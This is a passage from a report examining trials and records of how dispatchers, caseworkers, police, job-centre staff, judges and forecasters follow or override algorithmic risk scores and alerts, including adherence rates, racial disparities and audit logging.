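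Dispatchers started CPR instructions in 64.8% of the calls with an alert and 61.9% of those without. Many more patients went without instructions after a dispatcher had recognised the arrest than because the dispatcher had missed it. An alert designed to help dispatchers recognise an arrest could do little for the first group.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish dispatch tool had a larger effect on decisions. It marks the patient at highest risk when several are waiting for one ambulance. Spangler and colleagues tested it from February 2021 to December 2024 with adults who, in a nurse's judgement, needed an ambulance but not urgently. When a dispatcher asked for a comparison, the computer randomly showed or hid the marking.

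The researchers judged which patients had been sickest using the National Early Warning Score, a standard measure based on vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Ambulance crews recorded most of these signs on arrival, without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen the marking. The researchers had not trained the model to predict this score, so the comparison did not automatically favour the model.

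In the 1,245 situations analysed, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time when dispatchers saw the marking and 62.5% of the time when they did not. Random choice would have achieved 55.7%, which is high because there were usually only two or three patients and ties counted as correct. Dispatchers therefore beat chance by 6.8 percentage points without the tool and by 12.6 with it.

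Dispatchers who saw the marking chose the marked patient in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% for dispatchers who could not see it. The tool therefore changed the choice in roughly 27 of every 100 situations. An office that knew only the 80.9% figure might wrongly conclude that the tool was making most of the decisions. The net gain was about six correct choices per 100 situations, because the other changes either made no difference to the result or cancelled one another out.

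Adherence also did not rise as dispatchers got used to the tool. If anything, it fell slightly over nearly four years, though the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This is some evidence against the worry that officials grow more reliant on a system they use every day, at least where they have to request the advice and then discuss it with a colleague.

The improvement is uncertain. Spangler and colleagues had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. The main result only just reached significance (p = 0.047). The researchers filled in missing vital signs with repeated random estimates, and they report that a different random starting number could make the result non-significant. They also found signs that some dispatchers had repeated the comparison when the computer hid the marking, perhaps hoping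 to see it the next time, although the two groups of patients were still similar in age and sex. A second measure, which included hospital admission and death, improved by about the same amount (from 63.0% to 69.6%, p = 0.041), but it draws on much the same cases and its p-value is also close to the significance threshold.

The tool probably helped a little. The trial tested who got the first ambulance, but not whether the faster response improved patients' health.

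Spangler and colleagues attribute the disappointing result in Copenhagen to dispatchers not following the alerts, and argue for building more trust in such tools. The difference between the Danish and Swedish tasks seems at least as important. The Danish alerts interrupted dispatchers who were usually about to recognise the cardiac arrest anyway, and most alerts were false, which more trust would not change. Swedish dispatchers asked for the tool's help when they had to choose between patients who all needed an ambulance, a choice they made only slightly better than chance on their own.

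### Risk scores in child protection

American child protection agencies receive about four million reports of abuse or neglect a year. They cannot visit every family, so staff have to choose which reports to investigate, often within minutes and with little information. A wrong choice may leave a child in danger or needlessly put a family through an intrusive investigation.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a risk score in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to discuss new reports. After someone read out the allegation, a team member looked up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The computer showed the scores for some households and hid them for others, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

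The score predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could also look up themselves. It did not use race or the new allegation. Workers knew what data went into the model, but the screen did not show why a particular child's score was high or low.

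Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, a sensible choice because the agency's own records partly reflect how closely it watches a family. They followed 4,681 children. Those whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. An earlier draft put the reduction at 29%. The newer figure falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

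An index that combines injuries with five other types of hospital visit, such as those related to drugs or deliberate harm, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six types in advance, but not this way of combining them. Other combinations gave similar results, the weakest with p = 0.100. All six types of visit became less common. A temporary fault hid the score from the team for some children in the score group. These children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement.

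The most striking result is that 60% fewer children fell into the worst 1% of the harm index (p = 0.004). Grimon and Mills had not registered this comparison in advance, and it involves few children. Their cost-benefit calculation depends heavily on it, because they assume that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment. The trial as a whole gives moderate evidence that the score protected children, but much weaker evidence of how many it protected.

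*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton, another American county. Supervisors, who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, saw a risk score next to the usual case records. With the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

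The drop in reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a drop in injuries. A child in foster care has different adults around to notice or report a problem, so reports could fall even if the child is no safer. In the Colorado trial, reports from the police appeared to fall and those from schools to rise, though neither change was significant. Grimon and Mills concluded that the number of repeat reports is a poor measure of children's welfare.

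A third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, had less encouraging results. In 2022, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, according to Grimon and Mills. They published the trial's results in 2025. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) describe the tool's impact as unexpectedly modest. With the score, caseworkers were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

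This does not show that the score failed to protect children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which Grimon and Mills say was too small to detect effects on later outcomes. The computer also assigned the score to a team for the day instead of to a household, so the same family could come up once with the score and once without it. That makes any difference between the groups harder to detect over time.

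### What caseworkers did with the scores

In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams that saw the score did not investigate more children overall or investigate high-scoring children more often, but they still seem to have chosen better. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Among the children they did investigate, seeing the score raised the share with an injury from about 6% to 11%. The investigators did not routinely see the score, so it probably did not make them look harder.

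Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes fit this explanation. Teams that had the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody and to use words such as "new" or "prior". The reduction in harm was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with a question mark or the word "unclear" in the notes. The explanation is plausible, but these differences in the notes do not prove that workers understood the cases better.

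Douglas County recorded caseworkers' meetings during its trial, and Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions of 207 reports, some with a score and some without. Caseworkers first discussed a report and reached a view, and only then looked up the score, which also ran from 1 to 20. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

In one of those cases, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to contact colleagues already dealing with the family about possible sexual abuse. The transcripts do not show whether these changes protected the children.

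Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children with that score who later entered foster care, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. They had to decide whether to investigate, and nobody had told them which scores should lead to an investigation.

Caseworkers accepted a score without criticism when it agreed with the team's decision, but looked for reasons why it might be wrong when it disagreed. This resembles selective adherence, although the prior belief came from a discussion of the evidence, not from a stereotype. Some of their reasons were good. The model had no information about the new allegation, so its score could not reflect a recent injury or divorce. Others were mistaken, such as the belief that a parent's criminal record had raised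 the score, when the model did not use criminal records. All caseworkers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and the decisions to investigate, which they take as further evidence that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. But Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship in their county, even though later harm fell there. A score can apparently help a team without bringing its decisions closer to the score. An agency that judged such a tool by the adherence rate would conclude that the tool was useless and that staff were ignoring it.

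The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the two counties. The Douglas County teams formed a view before they saw the score, while the teams in the other trial saw it before deliberating. Asking people to decide first is a common remedy for automation bias, but it may make correct advice less useful, because people then defend the decision they have already made. A trial could test this by randomly varying when staff see the score.

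### Racial disparities

A model trained on past child protection decisions may reproduce past discrimination, even if race is not one of its inputs. The trials provide no evidence that giving staff a score worsened racial disparities, and only weak evidence that it reduced them.

In Grimon and Mills's control group, Black children were much more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. The gap was widest among children with below-average scores, at about 60 percentage points. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have made workers question a stereotype. They found no sign of a matching increase in harm to these children, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

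The sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. For Black children at all levels of risk, the investigation rate fell by 13 percentage points, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

Gaps in later harm also appeared to shrink, by 50% to 80%, between Black and white children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families. None of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills later traced it to a software error. They still consider a worsening unlikely for most of the groups, but urge more caution about the results for Black children.

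Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes in Northampton County. This is somewhat reassuring because the agency also placed more high-risk children in foster care, but it does not show whether the disparities from before the trial were justified.

### What full adherence would have done

Dispatchers in Copenhagen would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups if they had acted on every alert, according to Blomberg and colleagues. The computer had suppressed the alert in 32 of those calls, so dispatchers saw an alert and still missed the arrest in only 22. Some patients may have died because of those 22 failures, but the trial did not compare survival, and some may have been impossible to save.

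If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people whose hearts had not stopped, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This is fewer than the number of false alerts because dispatchers had already sent a full response to most of those calls. The extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the 54 patients would have survived and who else would have had to wait. Because missing a cardiac arrest is so much worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance, ignoring every alert could be the wrong policy even though a dispatcher who ignores a typical alert is probably right about that call.

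In Sweden, the drawback of departing from the advice was clearer. Spangler and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had always followed the marking, the sickest patient would have received the first ambulance in 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%. Dispatchers departed from the advice in about 126 of 660 situations, and by this estimate, always following it would have produced about 26 more correct choices overall.

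The colour of each marking showed how confident the model was, which could have helped dispatchers decide when not to follow the marking. But they followed red and orange markings about equally often, even though the red ones were right more often.

| | Red (high confidence) | Orange (low confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers followed the marking | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| The marked patient was the sickest | 78.5% | 67.4% |

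If dispatchers had followed every red marking and kept their actual choices in the orange cases, they would have sent the ambulance to the sickest patient 71.8% of the time, almost as often as with full adherence. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from overriding red markings. A service could ask dispatchers to give a reason before overriding a red marking but not an orange one. It would need to test this first, because the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance.

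The estimate may also slightly favour the model. Crews measured vital signs when they arrived, which was usually later for the patient who had to wait. If some of these patients got worse while they waited, the dispatcher's choice would look wrong even if it had been right at the time.

Child protection workers could not lawfully have followed the score in every case. Colorado law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is low. A high score does not justify an investigation if the new allegation does not describe abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore used the control group to estimate what would have happened if workers had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, about the same share as they actually investigated.

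Where the rule would have made the same choice as the workers, hospital records showed the result. For children whom only the workers chose to investigate, Grimon and Mills assumed that going without the investigation would have left them no worse off, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation helps. Under realistic assumptions, workers who could see the score did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the score probably outperformed the algorithm alone. This may well be true, since their assumptions favour the algorithm, but the safer conclusion from the data is that always following the rule would have brought no clear benefit.

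They also considered a narrower rule requiring an investigation of every child with a score of 20. Among children with that score whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above average when it had (p = 0.070 for the difference). The rule might have protected some children in an office without the tool, but workers who had the score had apparently already found most of the children in danger. Ranking children by score alone would also have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than workers made on their own. There was no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children compared with letting workers use the score.

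Departing from the model's advice seems to have done least damage where staff had important information that the model lacked. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which often matters more than a family's history. In Sweden, the model already had the nurse's notes and the answers to the triage questions, so a dispatcher who overrode it had less to add. Copenhagen's dispatchers heard the same call that the model analysed but could ask the caller more questions. Three trials in such different services cannot prove this explanation, and teamwork or the design of the screen may also matter.

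None of these trials deliberately gave staff false advice, which would be hard to justify when a mistake could kill someone. The trials therefore do not directly measure how often staff would catch a faulty score. Other researchers have studied that question using a scoring fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool.

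## Records of how often officials override deployed systems

Careful staff who agree with a good system can have the same adherence rate as inattentive staff who accept whatever a poor one produces. A rate of 100% may mean only that nobody is allowed to disagree, as in Australian home care.

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommendations and override 50. Office A has a good system and reviewers who look closely, while Office B has a poor system and reviewers who pick their overrides at random.

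| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 40 | 200 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 36 | 10 |
| Overrides that spoil a correct output | 14 | 40 |
| Adherence rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong after review | 18 | 230 |

Office A and Office B have the same adherence rate, but Office B makes nearly 13 times as many wrong decisions. The difference between the offices appears only in separate adherence rates for right and wrong recommendations. Office A's reviewers followed 98.5% of the right recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones, while Office B's followed 95% of each.

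To separate them, an auditor needs either the true outcome of each case or a known fault in the system. Outcomes can mislead because the decision may change them. If police protect a woman with a high risk score and nobody attacks her, the score may still have been right. With a known fault, researchers can calculate what the system should have displayed and check whether staff followed the incorrect output.

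### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has provided call workers at Allegheny County's child protection hotline with a score from 1 to 20 to help them choose which reports of neglect to investigate. For every child in a report, the first version estimated the risk that a court would remove the child from home and the risk that someone would report the child again. It then displayed the highest score. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory. A worker could still close the report, but only with a supervisor's approval.

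After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later published a fuller analysis under the same main title. It covered 10,946 reports up to December 2017 in which workers were free to decide.

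The displayed score was too low in 53% of these reports, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%, though most of the differences were small. Some differences arose only because information about the adults changed after the call. The effect on the mandatory flag was larger. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it, and appeared on 41 that should not have had it.

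Workers did not simply follow the faulty scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been justified. Investigators, who do not see the score, offered services to the families of more than half of the investigated children whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. When a report should have had a mandatory flag, workers were also equally likely to choose an investigation whether or not the flag appeared.

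Workers were less successful with false flags. They investigated 57% of the children with a false flag, compared with 66% of all flagged children, so they overrode false flags more often. But Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a false flag still raised the odds of an investigation to about 2.4 times those for a similar report without one. These investigations were also less likely to lead to services. With only 41 such reports, the estimate is uncertain (p = 0.02, above the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01), but it suggests automation bias at the one point where workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool.

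### Why the workers coped

The workers had the caller's account, which the tool did not use. They could also check the family's history in the county's data system, where it was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

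The screen showed only a score, with no reasons. Fogliato and colleagues point out that listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they did not need to check the original records.

Workers may not have noticed the fault. A worker who ignored the score and judged every call on its merits would also have investigated more of the children whose scores were too low, because those children were at higher risk. The fault also did not affect families at random, so those affected may have differed in ways that a caller would mention. The study is good evidence that workers used their own information, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a wrong score.

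Workers still paid some attention to the tool. After the launch, the investigation rate for reports that qualified for a mandatory flag rose from 65% to 77%, while the rate for other reports fell from 61% to 49%. The first rate rose even though most of the mandatory flags were missing. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

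Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Maryland courts, where people had made arithmetical errors in calculating recommended sentences. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. An agency therefore can't assume that staff who catch errors in one direction will also catch them in the other.

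### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Whether the workers' discretion made the system fairer depends on what it is compared with. Two research teams calculated the gap between the investigation rates for Black children and for white or other children before the tool was introduced, after workers began using it, and in a hypothetical system where the tool decided alone. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

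| | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

The second row comes from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. Their figure for the tool alone is higher than Fogliato and colleagues' figure, partly because they assumed the tool would investigate many more children than the workers did, while Fogliato and colleagues kept the total the same. In both calculations, workers' decisions were less unequal than the tool's would have been. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score more readily for one race than another. The smaller gap seems to come from the other information workers considered.

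A smaller gap does not make the decisions more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right more often than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%. The county then told them that one child sometimes appeared as several in their data file, and sent a corrected version. With the corrected data, the workers were right slightly more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%. The researchers no longer think they can tell from the data whether the tool or the workers were more accurate. Their measure of accuracy is also questionable, because it depends on whether a child later entered foster care, which an investigation can itself cause.

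The longest study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), compares workers' decisions with and without the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterwards, this gap narrowed by 3.3 points, and by 6 points among the highest-scoring reports. The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by 1.7 points, but this change was significant only at the 10% level.

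Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the change to the rule that sends the highest-scoring reports to investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception. If they are right, making overrides harder reduced disparities, even though letting the tool decide alone would probably have increased them. The share of reports that workers closed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months also fell, by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

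These results deserve some caution. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the year of the launch but later widened again, although the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. Two of the three researchers also belonged to the team the county hired to build the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the gap, but they studied a much shorter period and their estimates were less precise, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

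Risk tools may have different effects in other counties. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties, where staff used the tools after an investigation had begun. With the tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children but more often for poor children.

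### What it costs to disagree

Published override rates vary even for this one tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites early research in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers only the highest scores and the second covers the whole range.

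Some call workers interviewed for the same county review said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. An agency that wants reviewers to correct errors has to count that work as part of their job. Eliminating the extra work may not be right, though, if the supervisor's check is what reduced the racial gap among high-scoring reports.

### VioGén in Spain

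Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the algorithm adds up the answers using fixed weights and assigns a risk level. Officers can raise that level if they see a greater danger. By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for about 831,500 women, according to the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

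Reports about VioGén often say that officers keep the algorithm's result 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study. The figure also appears in Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that concludes that the system in effect decides how much protection a woman gets. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Officials again gave a figure of about 95% in a New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). These figures may come from separate measurements or repeat one old number.

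The ministry's rules require certain protective measures at each level, from occasional discreet checks on the woman by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. An officer who raises a woman's level therefore creates work for colleagues, which could discourage overrides even if no supervisor has to approve them.

The Star reports that a judicial review examined the killings of 98 women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. But the Eticas Foundation found that 45% of all cases received the lowest rating, so many of the victims would have had a low rating even if the ratings had been unrelated to risk. The ratings do seem to have some predictive value, since about 8% of women rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, compared with 14% of those rated at low risk.

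These figures don't show whether the officers' overrides help. If officers kept 95% of all 7.1 million results, they changed about 350,000, more than enough to study. Researchers could compare women whose level an officer raised with women who had the same original score but whose level stayed the same. If the women with raised levels suffered more violence despite the extra protection, the officers had probably recognised a real danger. If those women suffered less, either the protection had worked or they had never needed it.

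Outside researchers cannot make this comparison with the data the ministry releases. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, in *Policía predictiva*, say the lack of data makes it difficult to detect problems or discrimination. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight may not apply to VioGén. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, concludes that the system, as her team studied it, does not strictly meet the Act's definition of AI.

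The 95% figure is also becoming outdated. A new version, VioGén-2, has been in use since October 2024, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). Police received a new protocol for it in mid-2025. The new model removes the lowest risk level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. That change alone could alter the override rate, because officers no longer decide whether to raise someone's rating from that level.

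### Polish job centres

Overrides were even rarer in Poland. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, and the profile determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation blamed a lack of time, fear of criticism from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

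A rate this low makes rubber-stamping likely, especially since nobody could say with much confidence which profile was correct. But the rate may understate the staff's influence. An official who records the answers can change one to get the profile she wants, and the log will show this as agreement. Call workers in Allegheny County also reran their tool with slightly different data, though they did it to work out how the tool calculated the score.

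The override rate and the reasons for it do not show whether the few changes staff made got people better help. Finding out would require comparing the later employment records of people whose profile staff changed with those of people who had the same original profile and kept it.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

American judges have overridden risk scores far more often. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The default for people at low or moderate risk was release without payment, but a judge could depart from it by recording a reason, which takes little effort. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson calculated in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without payment if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29% were.

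Fogliato and colleagues summarise a 2019 study of Kentucky by Alex Albright, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after the change for two reasons. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from them. This second pattern could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated the defendants in her own court equally. Stevenson, however, found no effect on racial disparities once she allowed for trends that differed by region.

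It is much harder to find out whether the overrides made decisions more accurate, because researchers can check whether a released defendant returned to court but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Stevenson found that missed hearings and new offences rose along with releases, so some of the overrides probably prevented harm, though many others may have detained people who would have caused none.

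The law's influence faded as judges returned to their old habits. The effect of a risk score also faded at a child protection agency in the western United States. Because of software limits, staff there could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions made with and without the score from 2020 to 2023. The score made staff somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, mainly in the first few months. An override rate from a system's first year may therefore not reflect how staff use the system a few years later.

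### What an agency needs to record

The Allegheny study was possible because the county had kept the scores that workers actually saw. An agency that stores only a recalculated score would erase the evidence of a fault when it repaired the software. Even in Allegheny County, nobody could later reproduce the fault, so the researchers could not work out what it would have done to earlier reports. For each case, an agency should keep at least the following:

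| Record | What it allows an auditor to check |
|---|---|
| The output on the screen, the software version and the inputs at that moment | Whether the output was faulty |
| Cases in which the system gave no output | How staff decide without it |
| Any change to the inputs, and any rerun | Whether staff steered the result without a formal override |
| The final decision, its direction, the reason and any supervisor's approval | Who overrode the system, and what it took |
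| Which files the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether she had the information to disagree |
| Later outcomes, for followed and overridden outputs alike | Whether the overrides helped |
| The person's group and the office that decided | Whether overrides widened disparities, and where |

Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before Allegheny County had its tool, it could not confirm whether call workers had looked at a family's records, and the workers never learned what happened to the children afterwards. Without that feedback, staff had little chance to improve. Logging which files workers open would help with the first problem, although a worker can open a file without reading it. Such detailed monitoring could also make staff more defensive, so an agency might use it only for a sample of cases.

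Reliable data on outcomes remain the hardest to get, because outcomes are missing or distorted for many decisions. As with consultation tools, an agency can instead have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. It can also plant known errors and count how many its reviewers correct, using copies of closed cases so that a missed error harms nobody.

A precise estimate of how often reviewers correct errors requires many planted errors. Allegheny County had 41 false flags. If reviewers corrected 60% of that many errors, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. With 400 errors, it would be about 5 points. A system that errs in 2% of cases would have to make 20,000 decisions to produce 400 errors without planting, and the agency would still have to find them.

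## Human judgement in emergency forecasts and warnings

Unlike caseworkers, who may never learn whether an override was right, hurricane forecasters find out within days. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares both its own forecasts and those of its computer models with the storm's actual path and strength. Its records therefore show whether forecasters improve on the models, at least on average, but not whether anyone made good use of the forecasts.

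### From forecast to action

While a storm is active, National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasters publish a new forecast every six hours. Each one takes about three hours to prepare and covers the next five days (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). The forecasters compare several models, then choose a track and a wind speed. They issue a watch for a stretch of coast about 48 hours before they expect dangerous conditions, and a warning about 36 hours before. State and local officials then decide whether to open shelters, move supplies or order an evacuation, and residents decide whether to leave.

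People can step in at each of these points, but they have different information. The forecaster sees all the models, along with measurements from aircraft flying through the storm. A county official who sees only the official forecast is unlikely to notice that the forecaster followed the wrong model, but she knows how long it takes to empty the local hospital. Each step also takes time. If a county needs 30 hours to evacuate and waits for a warning before acting, its officials have about six hours to decide.

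Other hazards leave less room for review, or agencies deliberately limit it.

| | Time before the hazard arrives | Human decisions beforehand | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert | Seconds, or a little over a minute far away | Engineers design the rules | Staff withdraw false alerts and repair the system |
| Hurricane forecast | Up to five days | Forecasters write the forecast, and local officials decide how to respond | The NHC scores its forecasts |
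| Aid released by a flood forecast | Usually days | Agencies agree on a threshold and may confirm the forecast | Agencies and aid groups discuss what went wrong |

### The cost-loss rule

Someone has to decide how likely a disaster must be before it is worth acting. The cost-loss rule is to act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. Suppose it costs $1 million to evacuate a riverside hospital, and this would avert $10 million in losses if the river floods. The hospital pays the $1 million whether or not the flood comes. If it stays put, its average avoidable loss is the probability of a flood, *p*, times $10 million. Evacuating is cheaper when

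*p* × $10 million > $1 million

so the threshold is 10%.

If the probability of a flood were exactly 10% each time, nine in ten evacuations would be false alarms, and the hospital would spend $10 million on ten evacuations to avert one $10 million loss. At 30%, seven in ten would still be false alarms, but the same $10 million would avert $30 million in losses.

A false alarm is therefore not by itself an error of review. An official who evacuates the hospital at a 30% chance of flooding has made the right decision even if the river stays low, and waiting for 50% would be wrong even though it would lead to fewer false alarms. Similarly, ambulance dispatchers can be right to act on alerts that are usually wrong.

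The rule works only if the probabilities are right, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. NHC forecasters use their own judgement to assign a probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. In 2025 their two-day probabilities were generally accurate, but their seven-day probabilities were often too low, especially in the eastern Pacific. A port that starts preparing at 30% might have seen a forecast of 20% and waited when the true chance was above 30%. Counting false alarms would not reveal this error.

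The threshold also depends on who is acting, because moving a few trucks of bottled water costs much less than closing a city. A forecaster who leaves out a 15% risk because it seems too small to mention has in effect made the decision for everyone with a threshold below 15%. It seems better for her to publish the probability and let the people who know the costs decide.

The rule does not account for whether a town could recover from a flood. A town that could not has reason to act at a lower probability than the rule gives. The rule also treats each decision separately, so it misses that repeated false alarms may make people ignore the next warning. And if lives are at stake, officials have to put a value on them to use the rule, whether or not they do so openly.

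### Earthquake alerts

The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates ShakeAlert, an early warning system that detects an earthquake near its source and warns people farther away before the shaking reaches them. Strong shaking travels at roughly 3 to 4 kilometres per second. If an official took 30 seconds to check each alert, everyone within about 100 kilometres would feel the earthquake before receiving the warning. People therefore have to exercise judgement when they design the system and after an alert goes out.

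On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. People around San Francisco, about 180 miles away, received phone alerts with instructions to drop, cover and hold on, according to Reuters. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that he knew of no earlier false alert like it.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary explanation that the software misread signals from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

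Requiring several stations to agree is a sensible protection against one broken sensor, but it works best when stations fail independently. Here, three of the five had the same kind of fault at the same time. A human reviewer with a few minutes might have noticed that the suspicious signals came from stations with communication problems, but the software has to make that check instantly.

Taking cover disrupts people very little, so the cost-loss rule justifies earthquake alerts even at a low probability. The rule does not excuse the Nevada alert, which came from bad data when there was no earthquake. A hurricane that turns away from an evacuated town, by contrast, may have been a real threat. Still, removing every error like the Nevada alert could make the system worse, because waiting for more stations to confirm each earthquake would reduce false alerts but delay real warnings. The USGS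 says it is working on changes to prevent false alerts while keeping detection extremely fast.

Six days after the alert, members of Congress also asked the USGS for information about the incident and the criteria for sending alerts, in a letter published by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2025). They acknowledged that the agency had removed the alert quickly, but said the alert had confused emergency managers and the public. Since nobody had approved the alert, there was no operator to blame, and the members addressed their questions to the director of the USGS, which runs the system.

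### How hurricane forecasters compare with AI

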